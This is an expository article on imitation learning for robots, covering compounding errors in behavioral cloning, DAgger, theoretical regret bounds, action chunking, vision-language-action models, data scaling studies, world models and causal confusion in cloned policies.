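A step adds little to the loss if the policy gave the demonstrated action a high probability, and a lot if the probability was low. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11, a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. In the five-step corridor, a policy that gives each demonstrated action a probability of 0.9 has a total loss of 0.53.

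That policy would repeat the entire walk with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Probabilities multiply along a walk and their logarithms add, so the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the complete set of demonstrations most probable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that language models learn to predict text with the same objective.

### How one mistake leads to others

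Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will encounter the same kind of examples after training as during it. A cloned policy breaks this assumption because its own actions determine which situations come next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the policy's total loss can therefore grow with the square of the horizon, the number of steps in the task.

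Suppose the corridor is now 100 strides long and has side passages the demonstrator never entered. In situations the demonstrations cover, the policy takes a wrong action with probability ε (epsilon) at each step. A wrong action may take it into a side passage, where it has no examples to follow. In the worst case it never finds its way back, and every step from then on has a cost of 1.

The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε, and such a mistake spoils at most H − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

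expected cost ≤ ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = ε × H(H + 1)/2

For long walks this is about half of εH². Ross and Bagnell's bound is the full εH² because they let ε be an average over the walk. Suppose a policy always goes wrong on the first of 100 steps but would make no other mistakes on the demonstrator's path. Its average error is 0.01, so εH² is 100, and the first mistake does spoil all 100 steps.

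If the mistakes are spread evenly, the policy is still on course after t steps with probability (1 − ε)^t. With ε at 0.01, the expected costs are:

| Steps in the walk | Each mistake costs one step | The first mistake ruins the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 |
| 200 | 2 | 114.3 |

When the learner can't recover from a mistake, a 50-step walk accumulates about 20 times as much error as a 10-step walk. Growth slows on longer walks because the error can't exceed 1 per step.

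Many tasks fall between the two columns. In a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen (2006), the learner's input at each step is its own previous output. His formula gives about 29 mistakes over 100 steps for an error rate of 0.01.

The low-cost column applies only to a learner that can recover from its mistakes. A person who strays into a side passage turns round and walks out, but a learner that has copied only perfect walks has never seen anyone do that. Better demonstrators make fewer mistakes, so their demonstrations contain fewer examples of recovery.

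### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

One solution is to collect examples in the places where the learner actually ends up. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, called their version DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
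3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

If the learner wanders into a side passage, the demonstrator indicates that it should turn around, so the next policy's training data includes an example of leaving a side passage. The demonstrator can also take some of the actions in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't spend its time in places a better one would never visit.

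Ross and colleagues proved that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the policies has a low error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. If ε now stands for that error rate, and a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost when the demonstrator takes over afterward, then

extra cost ≤ u × ε × H

When the demonstrator can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to H. When a mistake is irreversible, such as dropping the parcel down a stairwell, u can be as large as H, which makes the bound quadratic again.

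Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, where a person supplied the actions to copy, and on Super Mario Bros., where a planning program did. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both.

DAgger requires much more from the demonstrator than ordinary cloning does. If the 100-step corridor took 100 rounds of one walk each, the demonstrator would have to answer 10,000 questions. This is easy for a program but harder for a person, who has to say which way to steer without feeling the wheel respond. DAgger also lets an unfinished policy control the robot, and its mistakes may be dangerous. Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, also exposes the learner to its own mistakes and needs no further answers from the demonstrator, but it too requires practice in the environment.

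### When cloning costs only grow in proportion to the horizon

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that this argument exaggerates the problem, at least for log loss under certain conditions.

They looked at whole walks instead of single steps. Let ρ (rho) be the probability that the learner and the demonstrator would choose different actions at least once during a walk. If they never disagree, the learner earns just as much as the demonstrator. If they do, it loses at most R, the largest reward available on one walk. So

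regret ≤ R × ρ

where regret is the demonstrator's expected reward minus the learner's. It doesn't matter which of the two does the walking when ρ is measured, because they pass through the same situations until they first disagree. This removes the step in the older argument where the error could grow, from the demonstrator's situations to the learner's.

Minimizing the log loss makes ρ small, because it fits the probability of entire walks. Foster and colleagues' result for n demonstrations is

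regret ≤ 8R × log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here Π is the policy class (the set of policies that training could produce), and |Π| is the number of policies in it. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose the class contains 1,000 policies, the learner has 1,000 demonstrations and δ is 0.05. The regret is then at most 0.085 × R. If each of the 100 steps can earn 1 point, R is 100 and the regret is at most 8.5 points. With 200 steps, the regret is at most 17 points. If the only reward is 1 point for delivering the parcel, R is 1 and the regret is at most 0.085 points, however long the corridor is.

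This is consistent with the table above, where the error rate stays at 0.01 as the walk gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of demonstrations constant, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from. If mistakes are spread evenly, keeping ρ the same on a walk twice as long means roughly halving the error rate per step.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The policy class contains the demonstrator's policy.
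- The demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation (at the same step, if the policy changes over time).
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each of the H steps, the logarithm of |Π| grows with H, and the regret bound becomes quadratic when every step can earn a reward.
- Training minimizes the log loss. The older bound can't be improved in general for a learner that only counts wrong actions.

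The third condition is easy to meet because most neural-network policies share parameters across steps, but the second is harder to meet with human demonstrators. When the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy can grow with H², even if the other conditions hold. DAgger can't avoid this growth in the worst case.

Under the conditions on the list, no method that queries the demonstrator can improve on cloning by more than a constant factor for every policy class. DAgger can still help in some cases, including when each step has its own rule and mistakes are easy to correct.

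Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy other networks. On a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, regret did not noticeably increase with task length when the total reward was scaled to stay the same. But the copying network had the same architecture as the one it copied, which guaranteed that the policy class contained the demonstrator. On a task that involved closing sequences of brackets in the right order, regret rose with length. Longer sequences needed a more complicated network, which the bound accounts for through the size of Π.

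### When actions are continuous

All of these bounds treat an action as either right or wrong. This makes sense for pressing a button or choosing a word, but a robot arm chooses angles and forces from a continuous range. If the demonstrator turns a joint by 10 degrees and the learner turns it by 10.001, the learner's action counts as wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, give an example in which the average size of the learner's error shrinks steadily with more data, yet the probability of being at least slightly wrong stays at 1. Foster and colleagues' ρ would then also be 1, and their bound would not be useful.

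What matters for continuous actions is whether tiny errors fade or grow. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they can grow exponentially, even in systems that seem forgiving. In their examples, the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly if nobody intervenes, and also when the demonstrator is in control. Even so, the learner's cost when it acts can be at least a constant times

1.05^H × error on the demonstrations

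until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how abruptly the policy can change its actions. The factor 1.05^H is about 131 for 100 steps. In the corridor, a sideways error of 1 millimeter that grew by 5 percent per stride would be about 13 centimeters after 100 strides and 17 meters after 200, if there were no walls.

The proof uses pairs of systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each demonstrator keeps its own system steady, but the same corrections would make the other system unstable. A learner could keep both steady by doing nothing, but then it would be a poor copy of either demonstrator. If it copies closely with a simple policy, it makes at least one system unstable, and its small errors grow.

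A policy is "simple" here if it reacts only to the current state, changes its actions smoothly as the state changes, and adds either no random noise or the same kind everywhere. The result covers every method that learns such a policy from demonstrations alone, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice in the environment. It describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that ordinary robot tasks behave like this. A learner that knew how the system responds could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable. Cloning also works if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states around the usual path. But if the system itself may be unstable, the errors of any policy learned from demonstrations alone can grow exponentially in the worst case.

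In a simulation of one of the researchers' difficult systems, an ordinary cloned network drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, especially when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. After the first few steps, though, doing nothing worked better than any of the learned policies.

### Committing to several actions at once

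In robotics, action chunking means that the policy observes once, predicts the next k actions, and carries out some or all of them before it observes again. Two systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, made it popular, and almost every large robot policy since then has used it.

There are several explanations for why a robot does better when it carries out a series of actions without checking new observations. The usual one is horizon reduction. A policy that chooses 10 actions at a time makes 10 decisions in a 100-step task instead of 100, so its errors have fewer chances to compound. A second explanation is temporal consistency. People's movements are smooth and connected, so a policy can copy them better by predicting several actions together. A third is that predicting further ahead teaches the network to extract more useful information from images.

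Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues argued in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (August 2026) that none of the three explanations accounts for most of the benefit. They compared chunking with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one and doesn't plan its actions together, so if it does as well as chunking, neither horizon reduction nor temporal consistency can be essential.

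They tested the policies on two sets of simulated robot tasks, Libero and Robomimic. The figures are success rates, using the best chunk length or delay for each:

| Tasks | One action, current image | Chunked actions | One action, older image | One action, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 69% | 89% | 94% | 94% |
| Libero-10 | 20% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| Robomimic Square | 69% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
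| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28% | 75% | 52% | 72% |

An older image can help a policy because human demonstrators pause. In one Libero task, people stopped for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to check the grip, and then pulled. The current image doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, so a policy given only that image pulls with some probability at each step and otherwise waits. Adding an image from before the pause helps the policy predict when to pull.

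The older image also reflects fewer of the robot's own mistakes. For smooth, predictable systems, Lazzati and colleagues proved that an ordinary policy's error can grow like 2^H over a task of H steps, while a chunked or delayed policy's error grows at most like (k + 1)^(H/k). With k = 10 and H = 20, these growth factors are about a million and 121, respectively. The bound for chunked and delayed policies assumes that the policy can predict the demonstrator's actions k steps ahead about as accurately as the next one.

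On Tool Hang, which requires precise insertion, a fixed delay recovered only half of the benefit. To explain the rest, the researchers propose that a chunked policy is more robust because it has learned to predict each action from images of several different ages and uses all of these predictions instead of relying on one. When they ran the same policy one action at a time and chose the age of the image at random, its success rate came close to that of chunking. The random delay also matched or beat chunking on three tasks with a real robot arm, in 50 trials per task.

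These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies couldn't replace chunking, but treating each group of five actions as a single action improved those policies a lot. So temporal consistency does seem to matter when a robot acts much faster than a person makes decisions.

In October, Goyal's *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) measured what happens to an error after a robot makes it. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2025 that long enough chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, as long as the robot and its surroundings shrink every error at a fixed rate. Goyal nudged one action in simulation, replayed the following actions unchanged, and tracked the gap between the nudged and original movements over 24 steps. In a second test, he let the policy choose a new action at every step after the nudge.

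Along the demonstrations for four Robomimic tasks, the gap was shrinking fast enough to halve within the 24 steps in at most 3 percent of states, and growing fast enough to double in 15 to 31 percent. A growing gap rarely shrank when the policy was allowed to react. Goyal concluded that arguments about growing errors can't fully explain why chunking works, since neither waiting nor reacting reliably removes an error.

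His results also cast doubt on an assumption behind Lazzati and colleagues' bound, that replaying the same actions never widens a gap. They report that this smoothness assumption holds in many robotic settings, so they disagree with him about this, or at least about how to measure smoothness. Their experiments with delayed policies don't depend on the bound.

Goyal's measurements don't show that exponential growth is typical of these tasks either. In most states, the gap neither doubled nor halved over 24 steps. The growth came mostly in the first few steps and then leveled off. Over an 8-step window, the share of states with a growing gap rose to between 61 and 70 percent, so any single figure depends heavily on the length of the window. He nudged the robot once per test and did not measure whether different chunk lengths changed its success rate, so his study can't show which explanation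 of chunking is right. It gives a reason to doubt one of the proofs, while Lazzati and colleagues provide the more direct evidence about what makes the policies succeed.

### When no available policy matches the demonstrator

Foster and colleagues' bound assumes that the learner could copy the demonstrator perfectly with enough data. Often it can't, because the network may be too small, or the robot may have worse sensors than the demonstrator or a different body.

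Suppose the demonstrator carries half the parcels into the left room and throws the other half through the door from a distance. The learner can carry a parcel, but its network can't represent the timing of a throw accurately, so only one in five of its throws lands in the room. A cloned policy still tries to throw half the parcels. It delivers all the parcels it carries and a fifth of those it throws, which is 60 percent overall.

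The log loss encourages this because it depends on the probability the policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, not on whether the parcel arrives. If the policy starts to throw half of the time, as the demonstrator does, that choice adds an average of 0.69 to the loss per parcel. If it starts to throw only 1 percent of the time, the average rises to 2.3, because the loss heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an action the demonstrator took.

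A learner that has inferred a reward for parcels in the room can try both throwing and carrying, find out that its throws usually miss, and carry every parcel. It can do this without getting better at throwing, but it needs practice or an accurate model of its own abilities to learn that carrying earns more reward. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues more generally that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to interact with the environment to discover which ones are serious. Since practice can be expensive and unsafe, the paper looks for inverse reinforcement learning methods that need as little of it as possible.

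More demonstrations don't solve the cloner's problem. If the best policy in the class is wrong on a fraction ε of steps, Foster and colleagues' bound for a learner trained to minimize wrong actions contains a term that grows with εH² and doesn't shrink as demonstrations are added. Training with the log loss avoids this term only if some policy in the class comes close to the demonstrator over entire walks, which is a stricter requirement than matching it on most individual steps.

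Questioning the demonstrator can also help. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated random pattern, but the second action can correct a bad first one. A cloner has to learn the complicated pattern, which may take an enormous number of demonstrations. DAgger, which questions the demonstrator, can get the first action wrong and quickly learn the correction.

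The reward learner's advantage depends on inferring the right reward. If it infers that the demonstrator valued the throw itself, it will keep throwing and missing. If it infers that only delivery matters, but the demonstrator had a reason to throw half of the parcels, such as keeping the doorway clear, it will deliver every parcel and block the door.

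## Why behavioral cloning dominates large-scale imitation

Developers train most of the largest robot policies by behavioral cloning, although researchers have known since 2010 that a cloned policy's mistakes can compound. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute, 2025) calls behavioral cloning the most common way to learn manipulation from camera images and other sensor data.

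Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Developers usually start from a network that already handles images and text, add a part that generates actions, and train the whole model largely by cloning.

### Learning from recordings alone

Behavioral cloning needs no planning or practice, so engineers can train the policy without a simulator and don't need a robot until they test it.

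This matters most when the alternative is practice on a real robot. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, attempts take time, equipment and often a person to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failed attempt can also damage something or leave the robot unable to continue.

A computer can go through recordings much faster than a robot can move. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained policies for 200,000 steps with 4,608 examples per step, about 920 million examples in all. Each example pairs one moment with the next 30 actions, which take the robot one second. A single robot would need about 29 years to perform that much movement.

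People can even record demonstrations without a robot, by doing the task themselves with a handheld gripper that tracks their movements. Xiaomi used such grippers to collect more than 100,000 hours of demonstrations for the VLA it describes in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

### Networks and methods from other fields

Training a VLA is similar enough to training a language model that developers can reuse much of the same software. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Robbyant's LingBot-VLA using standard tools for splitting a large network across many processors. They report that their code handles 261 examples per second on eight processors, 1.5 to 2.8 times as many as other robot-training code.

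The part that generates actions often uses flow matching, which is similar to the methods that generate images. Suppose every demonstrator swings 10 centimeters to the left of the tile in the corridor. In training, the computer picks a random number, say −30 (30 centimeters to the right), and blends it with the demonstrated 10. The network is given the blend and learns to predict the difference between the two numbers, 40. To act, the policy picks a new random number and changes it in small steps using the network's predictions. If that number were also −30, a policy that takes five steps, as Xiaomi's model does, would reach 10 in jumps of 8.

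Flow matching is useful when demonstrators act differently in the same situation. If half of them swing a foot 10 centimeters left to avoid a tile and half swing it 10 centimeters right, a network trained to minimize squared error outputs the average, 0, and the foot lands on the tile, whereas a network trained by flow matching can produce either swing.

Developers also reuse trained networks, which can determine whether a policy works. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared ways of training the vision part of a policy that pours water. The policy scored 0.90 out of 1 when the researchers started with a network pretrained on ordinary images and retrained all of it on demonstrations. It scored 0.03 when they trained the same network from scratch, and 0 when they left the pretrained network unchanged. The demonstrations were evidently enough to adapt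 a network that could already interpret images, but not enough to teach an untrained network to interpret them.

The connection between the pretrained network and the action generator matters too. Allshire and colleagues tried three connections in otherwise similar VLAs, all trained on 7,000 hours of robot data. On average, the robot got through 12 percent of a task with the worst connection and 61 percent with the best.

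### Instructions instead of inferred goals

A VLA doesn't have to infer the goal, because it gets the goal as an input. Each training example pairs a movement with an instruction, and training raises

log π(actions | images, instruction)

for the recorded actions. In the corridor, some recordings might have the label "take the parcel to the left room" and others "take the parcel to the right room". The policy can then learn to choose a direction from the words. If the person who ordered the parcel moves to the right-hand room, somebody can simply change the instruction, without recording another demonstration.

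Labeling a demonstration still requires working out what it shows. For LingBot-VLA, people cut the videos into separate actions and a vision-language model wrote the instructions. Xiaomi had too many recordings to cut by hand, so it divided them into clips of equal length and had a vision-language model describe how the gripper and the objects changed in each clip. This took about two weeks for the whole collection.

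Xiaomi's descriptions record what happened, whether or not the person intended it. If someone dropped a parcel outside the door, the clip would show how to get a parcel onto the corridor floor. The policy could learn something useful from it without anyone inferring the person's goal. Xiaomi then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly of robots, paired with the kind of commands people normally give.

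An instruction helps only if the training data connects its words to the right actions. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) tested a VLA called π0.5 on a real robot arm. It succeeded in 53 percent of trials when told to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but never when told only to lift the object. The first task also required lifting, so the robot could evidently do it. The researchers suspect that words like "lift" were too rare in the robot data used to fine-tune the model.

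### How much more data helps

Varied demonstrations cover more of the situations in which cloning errors would otherwise compound. If one person always walks down the middle of a corridor, the policy has no examples near the walls. With demonstrations from a hundred people who start from different places, a policy that drifts toward a wall is more likely to be somewhere a demonstrator has been.

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* measured a related benefit, how well policies work in new places and with new objects. The researchers collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. The gap between a policy's score and a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

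gap = β × X^α

Here X is the number of training environments, objects or environment-object pairs, and α is negative, so the gap shrinks as X grows. More demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and 64 objects, performance leveled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 available demonstrations.

They then trained policies on demonstrations from 32 environments, each with a different object. In eight new environments with new objects, the policies succeeded in 85 to 92.5 percent of trials, depending on the task. For two of the four tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon.

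These policies each did one simple task, such as folding a towel or unplugging a charger, and under a power law the last few percentage points require much more data. The researchers estimated, but did not test, that raising the score for placing a computer mouse on its pad from 0.93 to 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs of environments and objects, 37 times as many as they had used.

Toyota Research Institute tested whether demonstrations of other tasks also help. It trained a large policy on about 1,700 hours of data and fine-tuned copies on individual tasks. It then compared each copy with a policy trained only on that task. The study included 1,800 blind, randomized real-world trials.

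Across all tasks, the fine-tuned policies did better than the single-task policies. In simulation, they reliably beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers changed the conditions. The larger advantage under changed conditions is consistent with the idea that varied data helps by covering unfamiliar situations. Without fine-tuning, the large policy was about as good as the single-task policies in simulation and worse in the real world under normal conditions.

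The benefit did not extend to every task. After being fine-tuned to turn a cup upside down, the simulated robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The statistics in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* also do not account for random variation between training runs, so some differences on individual tasks might change if the institute trained the same policies again.

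The studies with the most data come from developers testing their own models. Xiaomi varied the amount of handheld-gripper data and measured success on four household tasks, such as putting away shoes, in homes and with objects that were new to the robot:

| Hours of gripper data | Success rate, developer's figures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The first 2,500 hours added 27 percentage points, and the next 17,500 added 22. Xiaomi reasonably says that performance shows no sign of leveling off, but each additional hour already adds much less. The company stopped these tests at 20,000 hours because of the computing required, so they don't show how much the full 100,000 hours helped.

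Wu and colleagues likewise report that LingBot-VLA's success rate rose steadily as they increased its training data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations for each of 100 test tasks, the model succeeded in only 17 percent of trials on average, compared with 13 percent for the best competing model. These figures, which also come from the model's developer, show that a policy can keep improving with more data and still be far from reliable.

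### Choosing a design without running the robot

Building a policy involves many small decisions, and testing each one on a real robot takes too long. With cloning, engineers can instead set aside some recorded demonstrations and check how well the policy predicts the actions in them.

Allshire and colleagues compared three such measures with real-world performance:

- Training loss is the error on the recordings used for training. Policies with a lower training loss generally did better on the robot.
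- Validation action error is the distance between the actions the policy generates and the recorded actions, for recordings left out of training. It was the best guide of the three.
- Validation loss is the flow-matching error on those same left-out recordings. It had no reliable relationship with performance.

With one vision-language-action (VLA) model, validation loss fell and then rose while the robot kept getting better. Engineers often stop training when validation loss is lowest, which here would have left them with a worse policy.

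In Xiaomi's tests, too, models with lower action errors did better on real robots. But *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* found that action error often did not track real-world performance, and *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in simulated tasks.

Action error can mislead, as the tile example shows. Suppose again that half of the demonstrators swing 10 centimeters left and half swing 10 centimeters right. A policy that always walks straight is 10 centimeters away from every demonstration, so its average squared error is 100. A policy that picks one of the two swings at random matches the demonstration half of the time and is 20 centimeters away the other half, so its average squared error is 200. The second policy avoids the tile but has twice the error of the first, which steps on it.

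Allshire and colleagues similarly warn that generating actions in fewer steps can lower the action error without improving the robot's performance, so they compared policies that used the same number of steps. Action error is probably most useful for comparing similar policies that generate actions in the same way. An engineer can't tell from it how often the robot will finish a task.

For that, they had to test the policies. They ran six designs on three tasks, with 50 trials per task. The table shows the best result that any design achieved:

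| Task | Trials completed | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing plastic bottles into a bin | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| Loading plates into a dish rack | 34.7% | 81.3% |
| Turning mugs upright | 2.0% | 35.3% |

These policies all learned from an internal collection of 7,000 hours, about twice the length of the publicly released dataset, ABC-130K. The public dataset has 134,806 recordings of 195 tasks, totaling 3,553 hours. Even with the larger collection, the best policy almost never finished turning the mugs upright.

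### Precise tasks and long tasks

The amount of data needed can grow very quickly when a task requires precision. Xu and colleagues trained policies to push a square peg into a square hole in simulation, varying the clearance between them. They found that the number of demonstrations N needed for a given success rate fits

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where P is the clearance, m and n are constants for that success rate, and c is the smallest clearance the system can handle. For the peg, c is 2.35 millimeters. As P approaches c, the first term grows without limit.

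Xu and colleagues also fitted a second formula, for how success rises with data at each clearance. The two formulas agree only if the logarithms are to base 2. On that basis, the first one gives roughly these numbers of demonstrations:

| Clearance | For 50% success | For 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 29 million |

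The larger numbers are extrapolations, since the researchers mention datasets of 200 to 2,000 demonstrations. They also trained only one policy for each combination of clearance and dataset size. The exact figures may be far off, but collecting more demonstrations is clearly a poor way to get from 5 millimeters to 4.

Xu and colleagues could lower the limit c by adding a camera to the robot's wrist or using a better demonstrator, so neither the task nor cloning itself fixes the limit. For very precise work, better equipment may therefore help more than a larger dataset.

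Long tasks are difficult because the robot has to get every stage right. Xiaomi reports that in a simulated kitchen, its model completed 80 percent of single-skill tasks, 57 percent of multi-step tasks it had trained on, and 32 percent of new multi-step tasks. The best earlier model in Xiaomi's comparison completed 15 percent of the new multi-step tasks.

For difficult tasks, developers often follow cloning with human corrections or reinforcement learning. Allshire and colleagues needed corrections to teach a robot to fold a cardboard box. Their pretrained policy could not do it, so they fine-tuned it on ten hours of demonstrations by people who followed stricter instructions than usual. It scored only 24 percent. The robot's general approach seemed right, but it couldn't make the small adjustments the task needed.

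The researchers then used a version of DAgger. A person watched the robot and took over when it got into trouble, and the next round of training gave extra weight to those corrections. Each round produced only about an hour of recordings. The person was in control for about 30 percent of the first round and 15 percent of the second, so the robot already needed less help. The researchers call the corrections crucial to the final result. Thousands of hours of varied demonstrations had evidently not covered the mistakes this robot made with this box.

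### Whether world models could overtake cloning

Cloning may lead partly because it suits the data and software that developers already have. If so, another approach could overtake it as that data and software change. One candidate is a world model, a network that predicts how a robot's actions will change a scene.

Zholus and colleagues at Meta built a world model called RoboJEPA. Given a picture of the finished task, it predicts the outcomes of many action sequences, and the robot uses the sequence whose predicted outcome looks most like the picture. In the corridor, it could compare the predicted results of walking left and right with a picture of the parcel in the left room, without copying anyone's walk.

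RoboJEPA uses a pretrained vision network and learned from 6,692 hours of recorded robot actions in 23 public datasets. Its prediction error on recordings from unfamiliar scenes was a good guide to how well it could plan. So recorded demonstrations, pretrained networks and offline metrics are useful for world models as well as for cloning.

The researchers tested the largest version on a real robot arm alongside two cloned VLAs:

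| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that these results aren't directly comparable. The VLAs had to interpret a written instruction, while RoboJEPA was given a picture of the exact result, which the experimenters took after moving the robot and placing the object by hand. The VLAs also had extra training on data from this type of robot. A fairer test would train both kinds of model on the same recordings and give them the same information about the goal.

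Even then, cloning would keep some of its advantages, including speed. RoboJEPA takes several seconds to plan a sequence of actions, using multiple processors. The policies that Allshire and colleagues tested generated a second of movement in less than 40 milliseconds, because they didn't have to search through alternatives. Several seconds is too long for tasks such as catching a slipping plate.

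Faster computers and better search methods may narrow that gap. Reward-based training has a different problem, the cost and danger of practicing on real robots. An accurate world model could help by letting a policy practice on predicted outcomes, but the policy might learn to exploit errors in the predictions.

Developers can combine cloning with world modeling. Robbyant trained its next model, LingBot-VLA 2.0, on about 60,000 hours of recordings, including 10,000 hours of human video. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) reports that predicting what will happen next was an additional training task, meant to help the model capture how a scene changes over time. LingBot-VLA 2.0 is still a VLA that generates actions from images and an instruction.

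## When the goal is confounded with another feature of the demonstrations

Demonstrations can mislead a learner even when the demonstrator makes no mistakes. In any set of recordings, some things occur together although neither is the reason for the other. For example, a brake light comes on whenever a driver brakes, and the left room in the corridor happens to have a red door.

When the demonstrator's goal coincides with another feature in every demonstration, a learner that infers goals can't tell them apart from the data and may settle on the wrong one. A cloned policy can make a related error, called causal confusion, in which it relies on an input that accompanied the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Causal confusion often appears as soon as the policy acts, even in familiar surroundings, because the policy's own actions break the correlation between that input and the correct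 action. A wrong goal can go unnoticed until the surroundings change.

### A driving policy that saw too much

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two driving policies cloned from the same recordings, which show the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One policy sees the whole picture, and the other sees it with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well. On the road, the policy with the covered dashboard brakes for pedestrians. The other does not, because it has learned to brake when the light is on, and the light comes on only when it brakes.

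The light is a good predictor because braking lasts for many frames. Suppose it shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier, and the driver brakes for 20 frames at each stop. The rule "brake when the light is on" is then wrong only on the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. A policy that follows this rule has a low error on the recordings, but it fails on the frame where it has to start braking.

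To measure the problem that the two cars illustrate, de Haan and colleagues gave some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In Atari games, they printed it on the screen as a small number. On Pong, the policy given the number predicted unseen demonstrations better than one without it but scored worse when it played. Across their tasks, policies with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them.

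De Haan and colleagues also point to driving results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two policies in a realistic video game. One could see where the car had recently been:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy with history also covered only about half the distance. The difference in collisions is less certain because the counts varied a lot. But the policy with history did worse on all three driving measures even though it predicted the recordings better, so choosing between the two by their error on the recordings would have selected the worse one.

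To find the inputs that matter, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then looked for the right subset using information that the original recordings don't contain, either by asking the demonstrator about situations where the resulting policies disagreed or by running the policies and comparing their rewards.

### Repeating the last action

A policy that sees two consecutive images can infer the demonstrator's last action from the difference between them, even without a cue such as a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the result the copycat problem, in which the policy predicts the demonstrator's next action by repeating the previous one.

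Their example is a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording contains 100 decisions, and the driver switches from the brake to the accelerator once. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in 1 percent of cases. A policy that uses the traffic light but misreads it 2 percent of the time has twice the error, but it drives off when the light turns green. The policy that repeats the previous action never moves.

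To check whether real policies do this, Wen and colleagues cloned policies for six simulated bodies, giving each the joints' current and previous positions but not their speeds. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. Its error was about 3 to 38 times smaller for the clones than for the demonstrators, so the clones were much more repetitive. One walking figure fell over because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it. Some clones of a running figure never started to run.

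Hiding the past from the policy would stop it from copying its last action, but it would also hide how fast the body is moving. Wen and colleagues instead trained a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal summary of what it sees, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The second network was also told the correct next action, so the policy had no reason to discard information that the two actions share. The table shows average rewards:

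| Task | Current positions only | Two sets of positions | Two sets, with the correction | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

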